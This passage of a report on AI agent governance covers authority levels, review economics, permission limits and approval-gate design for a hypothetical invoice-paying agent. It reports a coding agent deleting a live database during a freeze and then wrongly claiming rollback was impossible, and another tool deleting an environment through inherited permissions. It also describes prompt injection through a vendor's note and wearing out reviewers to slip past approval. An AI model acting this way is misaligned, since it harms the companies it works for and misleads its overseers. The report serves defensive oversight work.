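Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, argue that fixed levels of autonomy are too coarse and leave too much to the assessor's judgment. They score each task by how much users delegate to the agent, advise it and collaborate with it. They tested the score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, an exercise in which companies in a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped companies further up the chain and hurt those closer to the customer. One simulated game is limited evidence,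 but it gives some reason to doubt that more autonomy always saves money.

Five levels that a clerk can understand are probably more useful in the register than a decimal score, though the finer score may help the CIO's staff monitor an agent. The levels don't convert neatly to other scales. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) also has five levels, but matches each one only to an approximate range on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

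### Eight decisions and their levels

Setting the authority level by the worst answer to the six questions is safer than setting it by the average. If an error would be grave and irreversible, the AI should go no higher than "acts after approval". If the decision could seriously affect someone's rights, it should go no higher than "recommends", even where the law would allow more. If the number of cases or the need for speed makes the human step impractical, the decision owner should narrow the AI's scope before raising its level.

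The table applies this to an imagined company with a lending business.

| Decision | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Cases a month | Can it wait? | Would anyone notice an error? | Rights affected? | Authority level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulate meeting notes | Low | Mostly | Thousands | Hours | Yes, the participants | Rarely | Acts within limits |
| Pay a matching invoice below a cap | Low to medium | Often | Thousands | Days | If it underpays | No | Acts within limits |
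| Pay an invoice that conflicts with the contract | Medium | Partly | Thousands | Days | If it underpays | No | Acts after approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Rarely | Dozens | Days | When the supplier misses its money | No | Informs |
| Grant permissions in company systems | High | Partly | Hundreds | Hours | Often not | Sometimes | Barred |
| Choose applicants to interview | High | Rarely | Hundreds | Weeks | Rarely | Yes | Recommends |
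| Refuse a small-business loan | High | Partly | Thousands | Days | If the applicant objects | Yes | Recommends |
| Dismiss an employee | Very high | Rarely | A few | Weeks | Usually | Yes | Informs |

Some of these levels are stricter than the law requires. California, for instance, will allow an employer to rely primarily on an AI system's output when dismissing someone if a person corroborates it. But a company that dismisses a few people a month has time for a manager to study each file, and a recommendation from the AI might bias her before she starts. The AI may still collect attendance records and past appraisals.

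When a request comes in to change a supplier's bank details, the AI can flag it and show what has changed. A person then calls the supplier on a number the company already has, because the request may come from a fraudster. The AI may not grant permissions, because an agent that can do so could widen its own scope and undo other limits in the register.

The lowest-risk row also has exceptions. Notes of a disciplinary meeting may later serve as evidence for a dismissal, so they belong with the dismissal entry.

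Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, gave AI a low level of authority in a task with a lot of paperwork. IMDA reports that the bank's agents read customers' tax returns, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. The agents start work only when a set workflow triggers them. People check the documents after the agents assess them and again at the end, and the agents make no decisions on credit, risk or whether to accept the customer. The bank wanted more consistent analysis and less manual drafting, and neither required letting the agents decide.

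A level can rise later if the results justify it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that delegation should depend mainly on externally validated evidence rather than the AI's stated confidence. In the invoice example, that means comparing the agent's payments with what the company owed.

### Small decisions that add up

A cap on each decision doesn't limit total spending. An agent that may place orders of up to $2,000 can commit a company to $1 million in 500 orders. An employee or supplier can also split a $9,000 purchase into five invoices of $1,800 to keep each below the cap. Limits per supplier and per month reduce both risks.

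Totals other than money are easier to miss. Suppose an AI purchasing agent picks the cheapest supplier for every small order, and after a year the company buys 80% of a critical component from one factory. Each order was reasonable, but together they made the company dependent on that factory, a decision the head of purchasing would normally make. The register needs a separate entry for this total, such as "share of a component from one supplier", with a limit at which the agent must stop and ask.

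Errors can also build on one another. IMDA describes an agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. If the company looks at each step alone, the estimate seems harmless because it moves no money. ARC gives a system of several agents the highest risk tier of any agent in it. That is a reasonable starting point, but the tier may be too low if agents that are safe separately can do damage together. The company should therefore set the level for the whole chain, from the estimate to the order.

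### When the official decision-maker doesn't decide

An AI system may be listed in the register as "recommends" even though staff accept everything it recommends. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish between an agent's authority, meaning what it may decide, and its autonomy, meaning how independently it decides in practice. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, similarly compares an organisation's documented authority with the authority people exercise. He proposes measuring the difference using decision logs, patterns of influence among staff, and structured questioning, but has not yet validated the method. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so such differences are unlikely to be rare.

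Simple arithmetic can reveal the worst cases. Suppose three clerks at a refund desk approve or reject 900 AI recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours. Each clerk has an average of 90 seconds per case. If it takes five minutes to read a file properly, the clerks can't be reading most of the files properly, even if the policy requires it.

The company can then hire more clerks, send them fewer cases, or change the entry to "acts within limits". Changing the entry may be embarrassing, but it is often the best option for small refunds, because the company would then treat the AI as the decision-maker and give it a cap and regular checks. If the law requires a person to decide or corroborate loans or dismissals, the company can't make this change and has to bring its practice into line with the register.

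### What a review is worth

For decisions about money, a company can calculate whether human review is worth its cost. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month and makes an error in 100 of them (1%). If each review takes six minutes and costs $5, reviewing every invoice would take 1,000 hours and cost $50,000 a month.

The benefit of one review depends on three numbers. The first, *p*, is the chance that the invoice contains an error. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The net loss from an uncaught error, *L*, is what the company loses after it has recovered what it can. If *c* is the cost of a review, the review pays when

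*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The net loss from a mistaken payment can be much smaller than the payment. If the agent pays a $4,000 invoice twice and the supplier returns the second payment after an email, the company loses a few dollars of staff time. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company may lose the whole $4,000.

With a detection rate of 50%, the break-even loss is $5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5), or $1,000. At that loss, reviewers catch 50 of the 100 errors each month and save $1,000 on each, which covers the $50,000 cost of the reviews. If errors typically cost the company $300, reviewing every invoice loses money.

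The break-even loss depends heavily on the detection rate. At 13.6%, a rate taken from research on human review, it rises to about $3,680, because the reviewers still cost $50,000 a month but catch only about 14 errors. A company that assumes its reviewers catch half the errors could waste most of that money if they actually catch one in seven.

Reviewers also reject some correct invoices. If they wrongly reject 2% of the invoices they see, and each rejection costs $20 in phone calls and delay, the average cost of a review rises by $0.40. At a detection rate of 50%, the break-even loss rises from $1,000 to about $1,080. At 13.6%, it rises to about $3,970. The effect is modest here, but it would be much larger if a wrongful rejection stopped a delivery that a factory was waiting for.

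The company can improve on these figures by separating the invoices the agent is more likely to get wrong. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 invoices conflict with a contract or purchase order, and the agent errs on 4% of those but only 0.25% of the rest. That makes 80 errors in the first group and 20 in the second, so the overall rate is still 1%. If reviewers catch half the errors, and ignoring wrongful rejections, review saves money when an error would lose more than $250 on a conflicting invoice or $4,000 on a matching one.

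Reviewing only the invoices that conflict with the contract costs $10,000 a month and catches 40 errors. Reviewing the other 8,000 invoices as well adds $40,000 a month and catches ten more. The table therefore lets the agent pay matching invoices below a cap but requires approval for conflicting ones.

The company has to measure these rates before relying on them. If careful auditors check 500 random invoices and find five errors, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 2.3%. With a detection rate of 50%, the break-even loss would be between roughly $430 and $3,000. An early cap should allow for this uncertainty, and a larger sample would narrow the range.

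### Where the formula fails

An average based on past errors can miss rare, very large losses. Suppose that, besides making ordinary errors, the agent sends $2 million to a fraudster once in every 50,000 invoices. The expected loss from this fraud is $40 per invoice, compared with $10 from ordinary errors that cost $1,000 each. But there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the first month, and a company that then calculates *L* from that month's errors would miss most of its risk. Even an accurate average is little help to a company that a single $2 million loss would bankrupt. Such a company needs to set an amount above which all payments require a person's approval, regardless of the formula's result.

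The formula also doesn't account for errors arriving together. If errors are independent, the company will see between 80 and 120 in most months. But suppose a software update makes the agent misread the decimal comma on invoices from European suppliers. It might get 600 invoices wrong in one morning and none in the rest of a six-month period. The error rate is still 1%, but the company could run out of cash that morning. A limit on total daily payments would help, because it applies even when each payment is below the cap.

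Correlated errors also change the value of review. A clerk who overlooks the comma once will probably overlook it again, so having her check again adds little. But if she spots it, she can stop the agent and prevent hundreds of similar errors, so that one review is worth far more than the formula implies. Checking a few invoices from each supplier every day may therefore be worthwhile even where reviewing every matching invoice isn't.

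For decisions that affect people's rights, *L* itself is the problem. If it includes only the company's own losses, the loss from a wrongful dismissal is whatever the employee can win in court, which will tend to be least for people who can't afford a lawyer. Using the formula would then mean the least review for decisions about the people who most need protection. The company could add a sum for the harm to the employee, but that harm has no market price, so the result would largely depend on who chose the sum. The table's levels for applicants, borrowers and employees therefore don't depend on the formula. The law sets the minimum, and a decision owner who wants to give the AI more authority than the table does should have to justify it in writing.

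## Enforcing scope limits in software and contracts

A register entry such as "pays matching invoices below a cap" does not enforce that limit. An agent pays an invoice by sending a request to the payments system, which carries out any request from an account with permission to pay. The CIO's staff therefore have to build the limit into a system that every payment request must pass through.

### Why telling the agent is not enough

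A company can write the limit into the agent's prompt, the text that tells the AI model what to do. The model will usually follow the instruction, but it processes it together with the invoice, earlier messages and any other input, and results vary. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a body sponsored by five accounting, finance and auditing associations, warns that generative AI is probabilistic, can be "confidently wrong", and is open to manipulation through crafted prompts. If an agent obeys its instructions 99.9% of the time and receives 2,000 invoices a month that it must not pay, it will still try to pay about two of them. Withholding the permission to pay makes those attempts fail.

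In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software platform Replit when it deleted a live database. According to SFist (2025), the system was under a declared "code and action freeze", and Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Evidently, the agent still had permission to change live data despite the freeze and the instruction.

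When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent incorrectly replied that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. The agent's output also included an explanation that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can generate a plausible explanation that is false.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". That is a strong claim, but he was right to look for a fix that works even when the agent does not follow its instructions.

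### Identity and permissions

Each agent needs its own account. If it uses an employee's account, it can do everything the employee can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. A separate account also lets the CIO's staff shut the agent out without locking out the employee.

An AI tool that inherits an engineer's permissions can bypass approval rules, as reportedly happened at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make certain changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a Cord Cutters News article based on the same Financial Times story, adds that significant changes normally needed approval from several people. But the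 permissions Kiro had inherited were broader than intended, so the deletion went through without that approval.

Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. It blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. By its account, the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two accounts differ on the AI's role, but both describe overly broad permissions, which a CIO would have to fix in either case.

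*Least-privilege access* means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. The safest approach is to start with none and add each one when the agent demonstrably needs it. Such limits would stop an invoice agent from deleting a customer database, but they don't prevent mistakes within the task, such as paying the wrong supplier.

*Read-only mode* lets an agent read data without changing it, which suits the "informs" and "recommends" levels. It doesn't stop the agent from giving bad advice, or from disclosing what it has read if it can also send messages. In a COSO example, an AI assistant put unpublished product plans into draft emails to customers. The company added filters and required human review before drafts could be shared externally.

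A *list of permitted actions* is narrower still. The agent can call only named operations, such as "look up a purchase order" or "create a payment", and the system refuses everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden actions, because nobody can think of every harmful command in advance. But each operation has to be narrowly defined. If "update supplier record" covers both the telephone number and the bank account, an agent allowed to correct a telephone number can also redirect the company's payments.

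The limits themselves also need controls. COSO recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who review its output, and requiring several people to approve any change to a posting threshold, the point above which the AI may record a transaction unaided. Without these controls, an employee tired of exceptions could raise the threshold a little every month until hardly anything reached a reviewer, which COSO calls "threshold creep". COSO also recommends that prompts have a version history, an approval process and a plan for reverting to the previous version.

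### Caps on money and volume

Suppose the invoice agent pays the 8,000 matching invoices a month from the earlier example, or 400 per working day, with a cap of $4,000 each. Without a daily limit, 400 faulty payments of $4,000 could cost the company $1.6 million in a day. If the usual daily total is $400,000, a daily cap of $600,000 would prevent most of that loss and rarely delay a correct payment.

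The payments system should track the agents' combined spending. If each of two agents tracks only its own spending, each can record a total of $600,000 while together they spend $1.2 million.

Caps don't catch small, persistent errors. An agent that overpays every invoice by 1% would cost the company about $4,000 a day, or $80,000 in a month of 20 working days, without coming near the daily cap. The company can detect the error only by comparing what it paid with what it owed.

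### Testing, undoing and stopping

*Separating test systems from live ones* would probably have saved Lemkin's database. The agent works on a copy and has no credentials for the original, so a mistaken deletion destroys only the copy. The protection ends when somebody moves the agent's work into the live system, where an invoice agent has to work to be useful. Test data may also lack the unusual cases that cause errors, such as an invoice that uses a decimal comma.

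*Rollback* restores a system to an earlier state. It can recover a deleted record but not money that has left the bank. It can also discard good work. According to a description The Stack quoted, Replit's rollback affects the entire development environment, including database changes and edits by both the user and the AI. Staff should practise restoring the system before they need to, and they shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether a rollback is possible.

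*Logs* are the only way to work out which payments a fault affected, though they don't directly prevent anything. For areas of significant impact, COSO suggests recording prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its parameters and any plugins. The agent's account should have no permission to edit or delete these records. Even a complete log has limited value if nobody reads it, and the reason an agent gives for its own action may not be the real cause.

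A *stop procedure* must include switching off the agent, revoking its credentials, canceling any queued payments, and checking whether another agent is continuing the same work. Staff also need another way to pay suppliers while the agent is off, or managers will hesitate to use the procedure.

A company can test this by running a drill and measuring the time between the order to stop and the agent's last payment. The agent makes 400 payments in an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour. If the stop takes two hours because the only administrator who knows how to revoke the account is unavailable, the agent will make another 100 payments, worth up to $400,000. Training a second administrator to revoke the account would cost much less.

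### Turning a policy sentence into permissions

Suppose the policy is "The agent may pay matched invoices up to $4,000." That limit is the break-even loss calculated earlier for reviewing matched invoices.

| Words in the policy | What the software enforces | What remains unenforced |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent" | One account, which nobody else uses, can read invoices, purchase orders, delivery records and supplier records | Employees can still make errors in the records the agent reads |
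| "may pay" | The account can create payments to bank accounts already on file, but can't add suppliers, change bank details or edit purchase orders | A bank account on file may already be fraudulent |
| "matched invoices" | The payments system compares supplier, items, quantity and price with the purchase order and delivery record, and blocks a second payment for the same invoice number | The agreed price may be too high, or someone may have recorded a delivery that never came |
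| "up to $4,000" | The payments system rejects larger amounts after converting the currency, and applies limits per supplier and per day | Several small invoices may belong to one large purchase |

"Matched" is the hardest word to enforce, because if the payments system accepts the agent's finding that an invoice matches, the limit depends on the agent's judgment. COSO describes an AI agent that posts a transaction automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. A confidence threshold is useful when the AI has to read a blurred scan, but ordinary code is cheaper and more reliable for comparing $3,100 on an invoice with $3,010 on a purchase order.

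Split invoices remain a problem even with a monthly limit per supplier. If a $10,000 repair is billed as three invoices of about $3,333, each with its own purchase order, an $8,000 limit would hold the third for human review. The same limit would also hold the fourth invoice from a caterer who legitimately charges $2,500 a week, although the decision owner can give the caterer a higher limit. Software can flag the repair invoices as suspicious, but whether they are really one purchase depends on what the buyer and supplier agreed, which may not be in any system the agent can read.

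Permissions also can't make an agent carry out a task it should do. In another COSO example, an AI process records expenses that a company owes but hasn't been billed for yet. A supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process missed the change, and the monthly expense went unrecorded until the month-end checks. An invoice agent could likewise leave a correct invoice unpaid without breaking any limit. The company needs an alert for missed payments, for instance when an invoice is still open five days before its due date.

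Controls can also block too much. COSO describes an incorrect currency setting that caused an AI system to treat several matches between company units as exceptions, which delayed the month-end accounts by two days. A company that counts only the bad payments its controls stop will miss delays like this.

### When the AI only gives advice

Permissions limit AI less when an employee carries out the action. Amazon's retail website had a series of outages in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cited a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checkout, account details and prices for six hours. *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* (Canadian Occupational Safety) gave reported losses of 120,000 orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from another on 5 March.

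How much AI contributed to this is disputed. According to the Financial Times, an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

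The accounts of what changed afterwards also differ. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. But internal documents described in the press set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, with additional approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. Amazon's denial and the documents could both be true if the reset covers every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped with it.

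If Amazon's account is right, tighter permissions for the AI tool would not have prevented the incident, because the tool changed nothing. A register would have listed its role as "informs". Limiting how far any single change can spread would have helped, whoever made the change, and so would keeping outdated pages away from the tool. If the newspaper's account is closer to the truth, extra review of AI-assisted changes makes more sense. Even then, a rule that covers all changes to a critical system is easier to enforce, because it doesn't depend on engineers admitting that they used AI.

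### Software the company buys

A company that buys software containing AI usually can't inspect the model and may not know when it changes. COSO warns that this is true whether the vendor hosts the software, embeds the AI in another application or installs it on the company's own machines. A contract can entitle the company to some of this information, but it can't itself block a payment. It gives the company a right to complain, end the contract or claim damages, usually after something has gone wrong.

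The company should therefore keep its most important limits in systems it controls. A $4,000 cap in its own payments system remains in force when it changes AI vendors, while a cap in the vendor's settings may disappear. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the organisation that authorises an AI's action and bears the consequences should have the final say over it. The model's provider may know the model best, but it doesn't know the customer's contracts or internal approval chain. Wang would still give upstream bodies a strong role in deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release. The paper is one company-affiliated author's reading of policy documents and promotes his own earlier design, so it is not evidence that the design works.

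The contract should still cover four things.

*New agent features off by default.* The contract should require the vendor to leave new features, such as automatic refunds, off until the CIO's staff turn them on. It should define these features by what they can do, since a vendor may not call every one an "agent". MSD's rule of confining agents to the vendor's own product is a useful second safeguard if a feature arrives switched on.

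*Notice of model changes.* COSO wants companies to reassess the risk before a significant change affects operations, and says vendor changes may require specific notification obligations or independent verification. In one of its examples, a tool that finds termination clauses in contracts performed worse after a vendor updated its text-recognition software. The legal team found the problem through quarterly monitoring and reversed the update within 24 hours, but by then the tool could have been working badly for weeks. With 30 days' notice, the team could have tested the new version beforehand on contracts whose clauses it already knew. The company also needs the right to stay on the old version if the new one fails.

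Contract clauses that require notice of changes should also cover the data a product relies on. COSO describes a marketing team whose AI system kept producing summaries after one of its data sources stopped updating. The summaries left out a major competitor's new product. A clause covering only model changes would not have applied, because the model hadn't changed.

If only the vendor has logs of what its AI did, the customer may be unable to reconstruct a disputed decision. The contract should state what the vendor logs, how long it keeps the logs, and how the customer can export them, including after the contract ends. Colorado's new law requires compliance records to be kept for at least three years, so a vendor that deletes logs after 30 days is a poor fit for decisions covered by that law.

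Audit rights let the customer, or an independent auditor, check whether the vendor's controls work as promised. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get them, and an outside auditor's report may be the best it can obtain. The company should check which version of the product the auditor examined, because a vendor that updates its model every few weeks may have replaced that version by the time the report arrives.

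If a vendor refuses all four terms, the CIO can still buy the product for work where an error does little harm. For supplier payments, she could give it read-only access and let it recommend payments, but have a clerk enter each one in a system the vendor's software can't change.

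## Designing approval gates that catch errors

The invoice agent needs a person's approval for the 2,000 invoices a month that conflict with a contract or purchase order. The payments system can reliably hold these invoices until someone releases them, but it can't ensure that the reviewer notices errors. At six minutes each, the reviews take 200 hours a month. If the company's clerks have only 80 hours, they can spend an average of 2.4 minutes on each invoice.

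How many errors the clerks catch in that time depends partly on the gate's design and partly on weaknesses that most people share when they check a machine's work.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a commercial product should be. Still, a company that appoints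 its most senior people as approvers should expect them to miss many errors too.

Reviewers also tend to miss rare errors. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common. People may get used to answering "nothing here" and start to answer too quickly, or their attention may drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tracked attention drift in 60 people searching for either rare or common targets, and concluded that it was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

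These percentages won't apply to invoices, because comparing an invoice with a contract is a different task from searching an image. But the agent makes an error on only 4% of the conflicting invoices, or one in 25, so a clerk who has just approved 24 correct payments has little reason to expect a problem with the next one.

Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify more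 approvals, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like fading attention.

### Anthropic's comparison of people and software

The 13.6% detection rate used earlier comes from Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code. The agent used to ask users to approve commands one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, in which a second AI system checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives Anthropic's evidence for the change.

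A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, whereas auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

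Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. This is weaker evidence, because most commands are harmless and even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic is judging its own product, and it benefits if customers let Claude work for hours without interruption. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a company's staff would be. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from the company's own employees. But the same check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

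A second comparison in the August post covers real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is harder to interpret because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

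These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but only a very large bias could make a good detection rate look like 13.6%. A clerk who reviews invoices as her main job may do much better than a programmer who keeps getting interrupted by prompts. The company can test this by placing known errors in her queue. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

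### What triggers the gate

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Whoever writes the rules sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. These are two of the register's six questions, so the invoice agent's authority levels already fit this pattern.

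The choice of trigger can matter as much as the quality of the review. Suppose the company instead sends its 2,000 largest invoices to the clerks, and large invoices are no more likely to be wrong than small ones. At the agent's average error rate of 1%, those invoices would contain 20 errors. The clerks would catch 10 at a detection rate of 50% and about 3 at 13.6%. The 2,000 conflicting invoices contain 80 errors, so the clerks would catch 40 at the higher rate and about 11 at the lower. Size is still the right trigger for the few payments large enough to threaten the company.

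Some vendors also want the AI's uncertainty to trigger the gate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval. Uncertainty is a useful additional trigger, but it shouldn't be the only one, because AI can be confidently wrong.

If a gate triggers too often, people find ways around it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the agent's actions were approved automatically. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. A clerk shouldn't be able to switch off the invoice gate, but if she wants to, the decision owner should find out why.

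Outsiders can also exploit a gate that triggers too often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to wear out the reviewer. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions as cover succeeded 40% of the time. The simulation involved no people, and the result depends on how quickly Turan assumed reviewers tire. But a fraudulent supplier could easily try something similar by sending dozens of invoices with differences of a few cents before the fraudulent one. The company can set the payments system to accept differences below, say, $5 and to alert a manager when one supplier suddenly triggers many approval requests.

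### Letting users choose the rules

A CIO might leave these choices to users, letting each decide when the AI has to ask for approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

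One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. A third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

Participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond the request) than those who approved each action. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and when asked, they mostly said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 individually and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two unwanted actions without affecting any necessary one, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

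The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing the rules. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so staff saying they are comfortable with a gate is only weak evidence that it works.

The experiment doesn't show that a company's rules would protect it less than approving every action would. The participants were consumers who had nothing real to lose and spent about 11 minutes on the study. They wrote rules for themselves, whereas in a company the decision owner would write the rules and clerks would work under them. The categories were much broader than "matching invoices up to $4,000 from suppliers on file". After the random assignment, Yan added some extra participants to the rule-writing group only, although the initial sample gave a similar result.

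Requiring approval, or "ask", may not be a safe compromise between allowing an action and forbidding it. If a decision owner can't choose between the two, an approval gate passes the same difficult choice to a clerk who has less time to think about it. The decision owner should at least write down what would justify a refusal.

### Who approves

The person who uses an AI agent often also approves its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this user has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether its steps are safe and foreseeing their consequences. The two jobs can conflict. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, people who keep approving an agent's actions may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and may not trust it any more than before.

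In the invoice example, the buyer who ordered the goods knows best what the supplier agreed to. But the buyer also wants the next delivery to arrive, and may have caused the conflict by accepting a higher price over the phone. A clerk in the accounts department has less at stake, though she knows less about the order. It is probably best for the clerk to approve the payment and for the buyer to answer her questions in writing.

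*Beyond Automation*, a paper on AI in medicine, argues that clinicians need time, information and independence to supervise a system, as well as the competence and authority that the law often requires. An invoice clerk can easily lose that independence if her manager measures her by the number of invoices she clears, since every refusal then counts against her.

A simple warning may also help, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings make people less likely to take on an AI system's bias. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone check long runs of approvals by the same person. Rotation has a drawback, because a clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may notice an odd price that a newcomer would accept. A small accounts department might therefore start by checking long runs of approvals, which lets experienced clerks stay with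 their suppliers.

### What the approver sees

An approval prompt that shows only the agent's next action can hide a problem in the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

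The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided them among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
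| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a sentence linking them to the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. The summary sentence may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The summary didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

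Even with the most basic screen, these volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that half of the requests in this study were harmful, which gave reviewers good reason to stay alert. A company that tests its approval screen on a batch full of errors will probably overestimate how well it works in daily use.

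For a conflicting invoice, the clerk's screen should show the contract price, the invoice price and the delivery record side by side, with a sentence such as "This payment is $310 more than the contract allows." The payments system should generate that sentence from its own records. If the agent writes it, the explanation may repeat the agent's mistake, and fluent wording can make the mistake harder to spot. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's commentary from its automated check, so the commentary can't lead the check to a bad decision.

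The approval screen should show explicitly when evidence is missing, such as a record of delivery, because a clerk may take a blank field to mean that everything is in order.

### How much time the approver has

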